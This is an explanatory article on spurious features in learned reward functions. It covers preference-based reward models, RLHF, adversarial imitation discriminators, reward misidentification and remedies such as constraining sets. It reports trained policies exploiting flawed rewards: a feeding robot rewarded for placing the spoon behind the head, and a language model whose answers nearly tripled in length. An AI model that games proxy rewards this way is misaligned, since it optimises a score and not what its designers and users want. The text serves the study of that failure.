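# Spurious features in learned reward functions

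## What a learned reward is and how it can be wrong

A learned reward is a model that scores an AI system's behaviour so that training can push the system towards high scores. The model is fitted to data about good and bad behaviour, and it may come to depend on something that accompanied good behaviour in the data without making it good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted such a model to comparisons between a simulated robot arm's attempts to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The arm approached from the front in most attempts, and the learned reward tracked the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of the distance. A spoon behind the patient's head therefore scored higher than one that fed the patient.

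### Policy, reward and training

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The designer's wishes reach the policy only through this reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches at random at first, but through trial and error it learns to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm, because that rule earns more reward.

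A thermostat's reward function fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write one that uses a robot's sensor readings to reward cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A simple approximation often produces behaviour that maximises the formula without satisfying the person who wrote it. A person could score the behaviour directly, but RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so scoring all of it would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a model to a modest number of human judgements and used it to score everything else. Their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

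The true reward is the score that reflects what the designers want. In simulated benchmarks, researchers write it down, hide it from the learner, and use it afterwards to check the result. Outside simulation, they usually have no written true reward to check against, which is why they need a learned one.

### A reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations are one source of data. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method now known as adversarial imitation, which trains the policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier, or discriminator, takes a state s and returns a number D(s) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert and not from the agent in training. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wrote the objective for states alone. Training chooses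 D to maximise

average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over agent states.

The first term is highest when D is close to 1 on the expert's states, the second when D is close to 0 on the agent's. The agent then receives the reward

R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

A state with D = 0.1 earns 0.11, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30, so the agent earns more in states that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator then trains again on the agent's new behaviour, and the two steps alternate. Ho and Ermon's method matched the expert's performance at controlling a simulated humanoid, a hard task, with every dataset size they tried.

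The formulas vary between papers. Ho and Ermon reversed the labels, so D is high on the agent's states and the policy minimises a cost of log D. Replacing D with 1 − D gives the version above. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists two other common rewards, log D and log D − log(1 − D). All these rewards rise with D, so they rank any two states in the same order, but the size of the reward gap between states differs, which affects training.

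A short calculation shows what this reward measures. Write p_E(s) and p_A(s) for how often the expert and the agent visit state s. The best possible discriminator is D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_A(s)), and substituting it into the reward gives

R(s) = log(1 + p_E(s) / p_A(s)).

The reward for a state rises with the ratio of the expert's visits to the agent's. It doesn't measure whether the task went well. Any systematic difference between the expert's recordings and the agent's can change the ratio, including the overall brightness of the image, which Żołna and colleagues give as an example of a feature the agent can't control. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) noted that such rewards might not correspond to a true reward, although an agent can still use them to match the expert's behaviour.

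### A reward from comparisons

Demonstrations are of little use when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it, as with a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Preference-based reward learning asks for less: a person sees two trajectories, A and B (a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions), and picks the better. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each trajectory has a hidden score r and that

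P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

where r(B) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory B. Dividing top and bottom by exp r(B) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))), which depends only on the difference between the scores. With equal scores the model predicts an even split. A lead of 1 gives B a 73% chance of being the choice, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, where a gap in points estimates one player's chance of beating another.

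Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(observed choice) over all pairs. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the trajectories were clips of one or two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to compare two. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is much better.

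Because predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions. The loss is computed only on the pairs in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the network's scores for behaviour unlike anything in those pairs.

The two objectives are closely related. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that if every comparison pairs an expert's answer with a policy's answer and the label always favours the expert, a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry score orders answers by the logarithm of p_E / p_A, the same ratio that governs the discriminator. Ordinary preference data carry more information because a rater can also tell better from worse among answers from the same source.

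### Training a language model on a reward model

A learned reward that scores a language model's answers is called a reward model. Lambert describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, with the better answer in each pair labelled, and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, the language model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an RL algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

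The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026). In RL terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action with one score, so there is no sequence of states as there is for a robot.

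Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a KL penalty, and the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert gives the reason: the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and unrestrained optimisation of a proxy goes wrong. A reward model can also serve without any further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection the language model draws N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

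By 2026 RLHF was one of several stages in the training of leading models. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward with an automatic check of the answer. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify, while preference-based reward models apply to almost any task but need preference data and can be opaque. Newer designs for open-ended tasks still use a model as the judge. The generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique before they give a score. With rubric rewards, a language model assesses a response on each of several explicit criteria, and a formula combines the results. This makes training strongly dependent on the quality of the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Both designs still derive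 the reward from a fitted model, so developers still need to know which features that model responds to.

### Causal and spurious features

A causal feature is a property of behaviour that affects the true reward. A spurious feature correlates with good behaviour in the training data but does not affect the true reward. Tien and colleagues write the true reward as r(x), where x stands for the causal features, and the learned reward as r̂(x, z), where z stands for spurious features that the model can also observe. If z correlates with x in the data, a model can use z to predict the labels. For language models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly distinguishes causal attributes, which depend on the question and answer together, from spurious ones, which depend on the answer alone. For example, judging whether an answer is correct requires knowing the question, but measuring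 its length does not.

That division is a modelling assumption and does not fit every case. Some questions call for a long answer, so length affects the quality of the response. For the feeding robot, the true reward does depend on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but at a given distance it should not matter which side of the mouth the spoon is on. Tien and colleagues acknowledge that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another, and that a model may combine causal variables wrongly. It is therefore safer to ask whether the learned reward changes when one specific property changes than to sort raw inputs into good and bad ones.

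A counterfactual pair is two behaviours that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, such as the same robot motion with a background object moved, or the same answer with its headings removed. If the feature is spurious, the true reward is equal for both, so any gap between their learned rewards measures how much the model relies on it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires a robust reward model's score to be insensitive to non-causal attributes such as length or style. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if removing the headings lowers the score by 1, the model predicts that raters would choose the version with headings 73% of the time. The qualification "as far as possible" matters most for text, where it is hard to lengthen an answer without also changing its content.

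### Reward misidentification

Relying on a spurious feature does no harm while the feature stays correlated with good behaviour, because the learned reward still ranks behaviour correctly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes harm that arises when distracting features disappear or change at test time. Training can also break this correlation, because optimising a policy for high reward produces behaviour that was not in the data. The distribution of the trained policy's behaviour, called the policy-induced distribution, can be far from the behaviour on which the reward was fitted.

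Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low error on test data, but a policy trained on it performs poorly by the true reward. To test for this, they first measure the learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in fitting. They then train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true reward. Finally, they train a second policy on the true reward and compare the two policies under the learned reward. When the reward is misidentified, its accuracy is high and the first policy does badly by the true reward, yet the learned reward scores that policy above the second.

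When no true reward is available, the same tests need substitutes for it. Wiliński and colleagues trained language models using rewards from a discriminator whose only inputs were eight numbers per answer, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness and the answer's length. Discriminators of this design separated held-out expert answers from a model's answers fairly well, scoring a random expert answer above a random model answer in 83% of pairs for adult users and 91% for children. In a later run, they fitted a discriminator once, froze it and trained a policy on it. The fitted weights rewarded length, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, expert answers outscored the policy's in only about 8% of pairs. A separate language model used as a judge chose the policy over the original model in 79% of decided comparisons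 before this training and 58% afterwards. The judge is only a stand-in for the true reward, and any bias it had towards long answers would have hidden part of the decline.

A held-out test exposes ordinary overfitting, because an overfitted model has learned accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones from the same source. The same test can miss a spurious feature that runs through the whole data source, because the feature helps as much on the held-out examples as on the training examples. Tien and colleagues found that reward models with more than 99% test accuracy sometimes produced poor policies. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes overfitting, but it may not stop the model from relying on a spurious feature.

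A hand-written reward can also be wrong, and the resulting behaviour may look the same. For example, if the thermostat's reward used a sensor mounted beside the heater, a policy could collect full reward while the far end of the room stayed cold. An engineer can find that loophole by reading the rule that defines the reward. In a learned reward, the faulty dependence comes from the data without anyone choosing it, and it is spread across the weights of a network, so reading the code will not reveal it.

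The comparison between the two policies rules out a failure of the training algorithm. RL is unreliable, and a policy may perform badly simply because training never found a better one. If so, the learned reward should still score a good policy above the bad one. When the bad policy scores higher, the fault is in the learned reward rather than the algorithm. Tien and colleagues also distinguish their subject from goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward during training was correct.

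## How a correlated feature gets into a learned reward

When a rater picks the better of two behaviours, the dataset records the choice but not the reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one, and the rater always chooses the large red one. A reward for redness fits these choices as well as a reward for size does. The two rewards rank boxes differently only in comparisons missing from the data, such as a large blue box against a small red one, where the learned reward may favour the small box.

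### What unlimited data would leave open

A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions would produce the same data, however much the designers collect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) examines which reward functions remain possible given each common kind of data, and whether those candidates all lead to the same result in the intended use. If they all have the same best policies, a designer who only wants a good policy can use any of them.

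Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best, and neither does changing the reward for situations the agent can never reach. Potential shaping is a less obvious example. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After discounting, the −Φ(s′) in the next step's addition cancels the γΦ(s′) in this one. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(starting state), which the agent's actions can't change, so the best policies stay the same.

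Other differences do change the best policy. Suppose a task ends after one step with an outcome worth 0, 4 or 10, and a rater who never makes mistakes ranks the three. Values of 0, 4 and 5 fit the ranking equally well. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 5 under the true values, which is better than a certain 4, but only 2.5 under the alternative values, which is worse. A rater who makes mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes gives more information than one who makes none, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on how far apart two outcomes are in value.

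A reward that fits an expert's demonstrations can be badly wrong once the environment changes. Imagine that pushing a door opens it half of the time, and that the true reward is 1 for an open door and 0 for a stuck one. A reward of −9 for open and 10 for stuck has the same average, 0.5, so an expert who maximizes average reward would behave identically under both. If someone oils the hinges and the door opens 90% of the time, a push earns an average of 0.9 under the true reward and −7.1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, demonstrations from the old one can leave the action's average reward in the new one completely unconstrained. The result requires a reward that depends on the action's outcome as well as the action itself. Comparisons between clips of the two outcomes would reveal which reward is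 correct.

For language models, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that the additive constant left open by comparisons can differ from prompt to prompt. Such shifts are harmless. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting policy) × exp(reward / β),

and a constant added to every answer's reward cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. Scale does matter here, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

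Skalse and colleagues found that, in a fixed environment, unlimited data of most kinds, including noisy comparisons, is enough to find an optimal policy. This result doesn't apply to the boxes, because the theorem on comparisons assumes that raters judge every possible pair many times, and some of those pairs would show a large blue box. A source that only produces large red boxes would never include one, however much data it supplied. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the missing condition for text, which is that every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing. If two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects from the comparisons alone.

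### Three routes of entry

The boxes show the simplest route, in which a spurious feature correlates with a causal one in the data. The correlation may come from a common cause or from how the designers collected their examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that questions about professional topics tend to get formal answers, so a dataset may contain few informal answers on such topics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* suggests judging a correlation by whether it would persist if a different system generated the answers and different people labelled them. The link between causal attributes and quality should stay the same, while the correlations with length or formatting might change.

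A feature can also enter because the labellers respond to it. If raters choose confident answers whether or not they are correct, confidence affects the labels without making the answers better. The data then unambiguously favour confidence, and a model that rewards it has fitted them correctly. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat a reward model's measured reliance on a feature as dependent on who labelled the test data, since human raters and language-model judges may differ. Demonstrations can also introduce spurious features. Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how people act on their preferences, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual assumptions are too simple. For example, most methods assume that people are indifferent to risk, but people often avoid it.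 Such a method may infer that a driver who avoids a risky road dislikes its destination.

A reward model can also learn a spurious feature when different raters label different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model fitted to their choices may learn that jargon is good for everyone. They tested a similar problem on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They gave the reward models the applicable objective as an input, then used synthetic labels to test them on prompts from the other set. When prompt type and objective always matched in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on the mismatched cases, little better than chance. Accuracy on those cases rose as the training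 data mixed prompt types and objectives more evenly.

Finally, a correlated feature can get into a learned reward when the reward model cannot observe a causal one. In one version of the robot-feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid some of the information that the preferences depended on, including what happened to the food. Policies trained on the resulting reward succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the causal features. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The learned reward put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and also on a joint angle and two components of the arm's action that had no bearing on the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the hidden information, so the policy itself did not need it.

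When a reward model can't observe something that affects the true reward, it can give weight to a correlated feature instead. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true reward is q + u, where the model observes q and a third quantity z, but not u. If u equals 0.8z plus unrelated noise in the data, the best available prediction of the reward is q + 0.8z. The bias is hard to remove because the spurious weight on z makes the model more accurate on held-out data, although a model that ignored z would be safer once z and u were no longer correlated.

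### Why training often favours the wrong candidate

When several rewards fit equally well, which one is learned depends on the training method and on how the model represents its inputs. This has been studied in classifiers as shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Most of the experiments involved ordinary classification, but the findings are relevant to reward models because fitting a Bradley–Terry reward amounts to training a classifier, with the usual log-loss, on the difference between two scores.

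In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated artificial data from two features and varied the strength of each feature's signal. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, neural networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If the difference in strength was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Similarly, a standard image classifier depended too heavily on whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels.

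A feature's availability also depends on its complexity. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks favour features with a simple linear relation to the label over features that require further computation, a tendency often called simplicity bias. In text, this puts quality at a disadvantage to length, because a model can count words far more easily than it can check an argument. Tien and colleagues met the same difficulty with a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The reward model received all the positions and forces needed to recognise a scratch, yet failed to learn to recognise one. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

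A model can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on examples with 300 input features. One feature equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but agreed with the label in only 90% of training examples. The rest were random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

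A linear model can favour a shortcut over a feature that predicts the label perfectly, because gradient descent on such data tends towards the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin. A large input needs only a small weight, so using the shortcut for most examples and memorising the exceptions from noise in the inputs can take smaller weights overall than relying on the perfect feature. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models relatively unbiased and saw a clear bias only after adding a layer of nonlinear units. Their inputs contained no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions, which probably accounts for the difference. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability at several levels of correlation with the true label and found that it rose with the correlation. A strongly correlated feature may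 therefore be both more predictive and more available.

### A worked example: quality and length

The following example makes the arithmetic visible. Each answer has a quality q and a length l, on scales chosen so that the two are equal in every training pair. The true reward is q. The model represents length at three times the amplitude, so its inputs are q and 3l, and its score is

score = w₁ × q + w₂ × 3l.

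Suppose that whenever one answer exceeds another by d in quality, it also exceeds it by 3d in length. If the learned reward puts weight w₁ on quality and w₂ on length, the gap between their scores is d(w₁ + 3w₂). When raters choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true reward, which is quality with weight 1, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. These include (1, 0), which rewards only quality, (0, 1/3), which rewards only length, and every mixture on the line between them.

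Gradient descent picks one of these mixtures. Each pair pushes a weight in proportion to the difference in the corresponding input, which is d for quality and 3d for length. Starting from zero, the weights move in the ratio 1 to 3 until they reach the line at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. Since w₂ multiplies 3l, the fitted reward is

0.1q + 0.9l.

The amplitude scales both the updates and the input, so a factor of 3 produces a ratio of 9.

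On every held-out pair of the same kind, the difference in quality, q, equals the difference in length, l, so the fitted reward, 0.1q + 0.9l, equals the true one. The two rewards disagree about an answer that is 1 unit better than its rival and 0.2 units shorter. The true reward puts this answer ahead by 1, so raters should choose it 73% of the time. The fitted reward puts it behind, because 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, and the predicted rate falls to 48%. The fitted reward ranks the worse answer higher whenever its extra length is more than one-ninth of its deficit in quality. If the model had represented both features at the same amplitude, the fitted reward would have been 0.5q + 0.5l, and the better answer would have stayed ahead by 0.4.

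The example assumes that length never varies independently of quality. If it sometimes did, the loss would have a single minimum, with all the weight on quality, and this two-input model would reach it given enough data and training. Real reward models have far more inputs and less exact correlations, but Lamparth and colleagues describe a correlation between reward and length as a recurring problem.

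### Whether more data, capacity or regularization would settle it

A larger dataset can't fix the problem in the worked example, because every additional pair pushes the weights in the same direction. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports a test with simulated cubes, in which the larger cube always had the same colour in a given task. A standard reward model for the picking task ranked 98% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved the baseline methods only marginally.

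The objection is stronger when the correlation is imperfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined a true reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions a weight of three quarters, then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. Both features were causal, so the model only had to learn the right weights.

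| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar test pairs | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs barely moved, while accuracy on the others fell steadily. The correlation is 0.63 in the full source dataset. Unlimited data would in principle solve this version of the problem, because every combination of scores still occurs, but the informative combinations may be too rare in a finite dataset.

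More data helped on some of the tasks that Tien and colleagues tested. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, compared with 99% under the true reward. Success at scratching rose only from 0% to about 1%, compared with 97% under the true reward. In a simpler running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on one input, the learned reward was clearly misidentified only with the smallest dataset.

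Using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues compared two sizes of reward network using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions on a chosen set of behaviour. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that arose during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). Hermann and colleagues likewise found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts.

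Generic regularization usually penalizes large weights, which in the worked example favours a reward that uses length. The sum of squared weights is 1 for quality alone, 0.11 for length alone and 0.10 for the mixture that gradient descent finds. Puli and colleagues also found that shortcut learning persisted under such a penalty. They did better with losses that discourage large differences in margin between examples, since a shortcut gives wide margins where it works and narrow ones where it fails. This requires some training examples on which the shortcut fails, because with an exact tie every candidate gives identical margins.

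New data help when they distinguish between the candidates. If the worked example also included pairs with equal quality but different lengths, and raters split evenly on them, the fit would also require 3w₂ = 0, and the only solution would use quality alone. Data from several environments can also distinguish between the candidates if the correlation differs across environments. In an image-based version of the cube experiment, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. A reward model trained jointly on two tasks ranked 17% of colour-swapped picking pairs correctly, and one trained on four tasks ranked 53% correctly. Asking raters for their reasons also adds information. In the version without images, a method that used the stated reason "the cube is larger" ranked 91% of the swapped picking pairs correctly with 2,000 comparisons per task.

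Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward when each resolves something the other leaves open. They add that most common sources leave similar gaps within a single environment, which suggests that a second environment may help more than a second kind of feedback.

Separating the features does not correct biased labels. If raters like length for its own sake, they will also choose the longer answer in the equal-quality pairs, and the model will still learn the wrong reward from the new data. Correcting this requires labels from people or procedures without the same bias. When the problem is that different groups rate different prompts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to raters at random. If a causal feature is missing from the reward model's input, it has to be added. Thousands more clips of the spoon would not have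 helped a reward model that had no information about the food.

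## Imitation discriminators that recognise the scene instead of the task

In adversarial imitation, the training data keep changing because half of the discriminator's examples come from an agent that is still learning, whereas in preference learning the designers usually collect the comparisons before fitting the reward. Żołna and colleagues showed that the changing data push the discriminator towards irrelevant features as the agent gets better at the task.

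### How progress at the task changes the reward

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a red block and the discriminator sees camera images. Early in training, the expert's images often show the block in the air and the agent's almost never do. The discriminator can tell them apart by the block's height or by something irrelevant, such as the lighting. While it uses the height, the agent gets more reward for lifting. As the agent learns to lift, the height becomes a poor guide to who produced an image. The discriminator is still trained to use any difference between the two sets of images, so it relies more and more on the lighting. The reward then carries less information about the task, and the agent's performance falls.

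The ideal discriminator's reward is log(1 + p_E / p_A). Suppose the block is in the air in 60% of the expert's frames. If it is in the air in only 5% of the agent's frames, a frame with the block in the air earns log(1 + 0.60/0.05) = 2.56 and a frame with the block on the table earns 0.35. If the agent reaches 50%, the two rewards are 0.79 and 0.59. The smaller gap is harmless on its own, because the agent has almost matched the expert.

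Now suppose that 80% of the expert's frames are bright but only 20% of the agent's are, and that brightness has nothing to do with lifting. The ratio p_E / p_A is then four times as large in bright frames and a quarter as large in dim ones. With the agent still lifting in 50% of its frames, the rewards are:

| | Bright frame | Dim frame |
|---|---|---|
| Block in the air | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| Block on the table | 1.44 | 0.18 |

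A failure in bright light earns more than five times as much as a success in dim light.

In image generation, where adversarial training began, the generator controls every pixel and can correct any feature that distinguishes its images from real ones. A robot can't change the overall brightness of its camera image, the colour of its own gripper or the positions in which the objects start. Żołna and colleagues consider such features especially troublesome. If they differ between the robot's episodes and the demonstrations, the difference persists however long the robot trains, and the reward varies between episodes for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions.

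If the feature identifies the agent perfectly, D is close to 0 on all of the agent's frames. Raising D from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the reward, so even a discriminator that responds a little to lifting would give the agent almost no incentive to lift.

One partial remedy is to keep successful behaviour rare in the agent's data. Żołna and colleagues restart an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. The agent then spends little time holding the block up, so a raised block remains a good sign that the data came from the expert. On three tasks with a simulated arm, this early stopping was enough to reach human performance. Stopping at a fixed step could also work well, but no single step suited all three tasks.

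### Experiments with blocks, colours and layouts

For the main experiments, people steered simulated robot arms with a hand controller and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. The true reward, which the imitation agents never received, was 1 for every step on which the task was solved and 0 otherwise. An evaluation episode lasted 200 steps, so the maximum total reward was 200.

The first four tasks, which included lifting, stacking and insertion, had no deliberately added spurious features, but standard adversarial imitation still failed on them. Adding early stopping helped, though the agent still failed completely at insertion. The full method, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), also constrains the discriminator, and it reached the expert's level on all four tasks. An RL agent trained on the true reward solved only lifting, even though it also had the demonstrations.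 The true reward stays at 0 until the task is solved, but a discriminator can reward partial progress, which is a reason to use a learned reward even when a correct one is available.

Next, the researchers gave the expert's gripper a different colour from the agent's, to imitate the scratches and wear that a real robot picks up after data collection. The version with early stopping alone got worse at lifting, while TRAIL scored higher than the expert.

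The researchers' second change was to add a blue block and a green block to the lifting task for both the expert and the agent. The robot now looked the same in both cases, but the discriminators in the baseline methods still reached perfect accuracy by memorising the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations and classifying frames with any other layout as the agent's. Every baseline that used a discriminator performed worse. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without a discriminator, did about as well as before, so the extra blocks had not made lifting itself much harder.

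To check this explanation, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from layouts that appeared in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use layout to tell the agent from the expert. The early-stopping version then performed much better, even though the evaluation episodes did not reuse those layouts. The researchers also recorded 25 new demonstrations. The early-stopping discriminator gave scores near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 to the new ones, classifying them as the agent's behaviour. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores.

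New demonstrations revealed that the discriminator had memorised layouts, because each layout appeared in only one recording. They would not reveal whether it relied on the gripper's colour, which would be the same in every recording.

Generic regularization is a poor fit for the layout problem, because the discriminator must use the red block's position to reward lifting and ignore only the positions of the other two blocks. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It did slightly better than the standard method but still failed with the extra blocks. A small discriminator on top of fixed, random image features did better, and with early stopping it outperformed behavioural cloning, though it remained well below TRAIL.

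The last test measured how much an agent can learn from a reward that only identifies the source of a frame. An "oracle" discriminator gave a reward of 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame. On plain lifting, agents trained this way scored about half as much as TRAIL. With the extra blocks, they averaged less than 5 out of 200. The partial success on plain lifting probably came from the demonstrations, which the researchers had put in the agent's memory of past experience. Those frames had a reward of 1, so the agent could learn to value states that resembled them. An agent's partial progress is therefore weak evidence that its discriminator has learned anything about the task.

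### Constraining sets

TRAIL gives the discriminator two additional sets of frames, one from the expert and one from the agent. The designer chooses these constraining sets so that only spurious features distinguish them. The opening frames of each episode are convenient because the arm has hardly moved, so they show the gripper, the lighting and the layout but almost nothing of the expert's skill. The designer can also record random movements in both the expert's setting and the agent's.

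Let G(expert, agent) be the ordinary discriminator objective for a given set of expert frames and a given set of agent frames. TRAIL trains the discriminator to maximise

G(expert frames, agent frames) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] × G(expert constraining frames, agent constraining frames).

Accuracy here is the share of constraining frames that the discriminator classifies correctly, averaged over the two sets. The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] equals 1 when accuracy is at least one half and 0 otherwise, so the discriminator can improve its objective by classifying constraining frames less well only until accuracy drops below one half. Without this factor, training could push the discriminator until it classified every constraining frame wrongly. It would then still depend on the scene, but with the labels reversed.

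The designer doesn't have to know which features are spurious. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode for every task. On the two tasks where they varied the number, anything from 1 to 20 worked well, and performance declined gradually beyond 20. In the hardest version of lifting, which combined the extra blocks with the changed gripper, early frames worked about as well as random movements, while standard adversarial imitation made no progress.

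All these methods also used data augmentation, which here meant randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images, cropping and rotating them, and adding noise. The researchers then repeated two of the tasks without augmentation. The table shows the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
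|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Early stopping only | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | Early stopping only | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation alone gave a reward of about 30, and adding the constraining sets raised it to about 180. But the sets were not enough by themselves, since TRAIL without augmentation reached only 10. Perhaps the network memorised the constraining images and treated them as exceptions. Augmentation would make that harder by randomly altering the images.

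The remedy depends on constraining frames that contain the spurious feature and nothing that matters to the task. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that such sets may be difficult or impossible to build when the irrelevant differences change over time. For example, the demonstrator's hand might enter the picture at the end of each recording to reset the blocks. The hand would be missing from the opening frames and from random movements recorded without a reset, so the constraint would not stop the discriminator from treating the hand as a sign of success. Conversely, if an expert started each episode by choosing a good position for the arm, the early frames would contain evidence of skill, and the constraint would stop the discriminator from using it.

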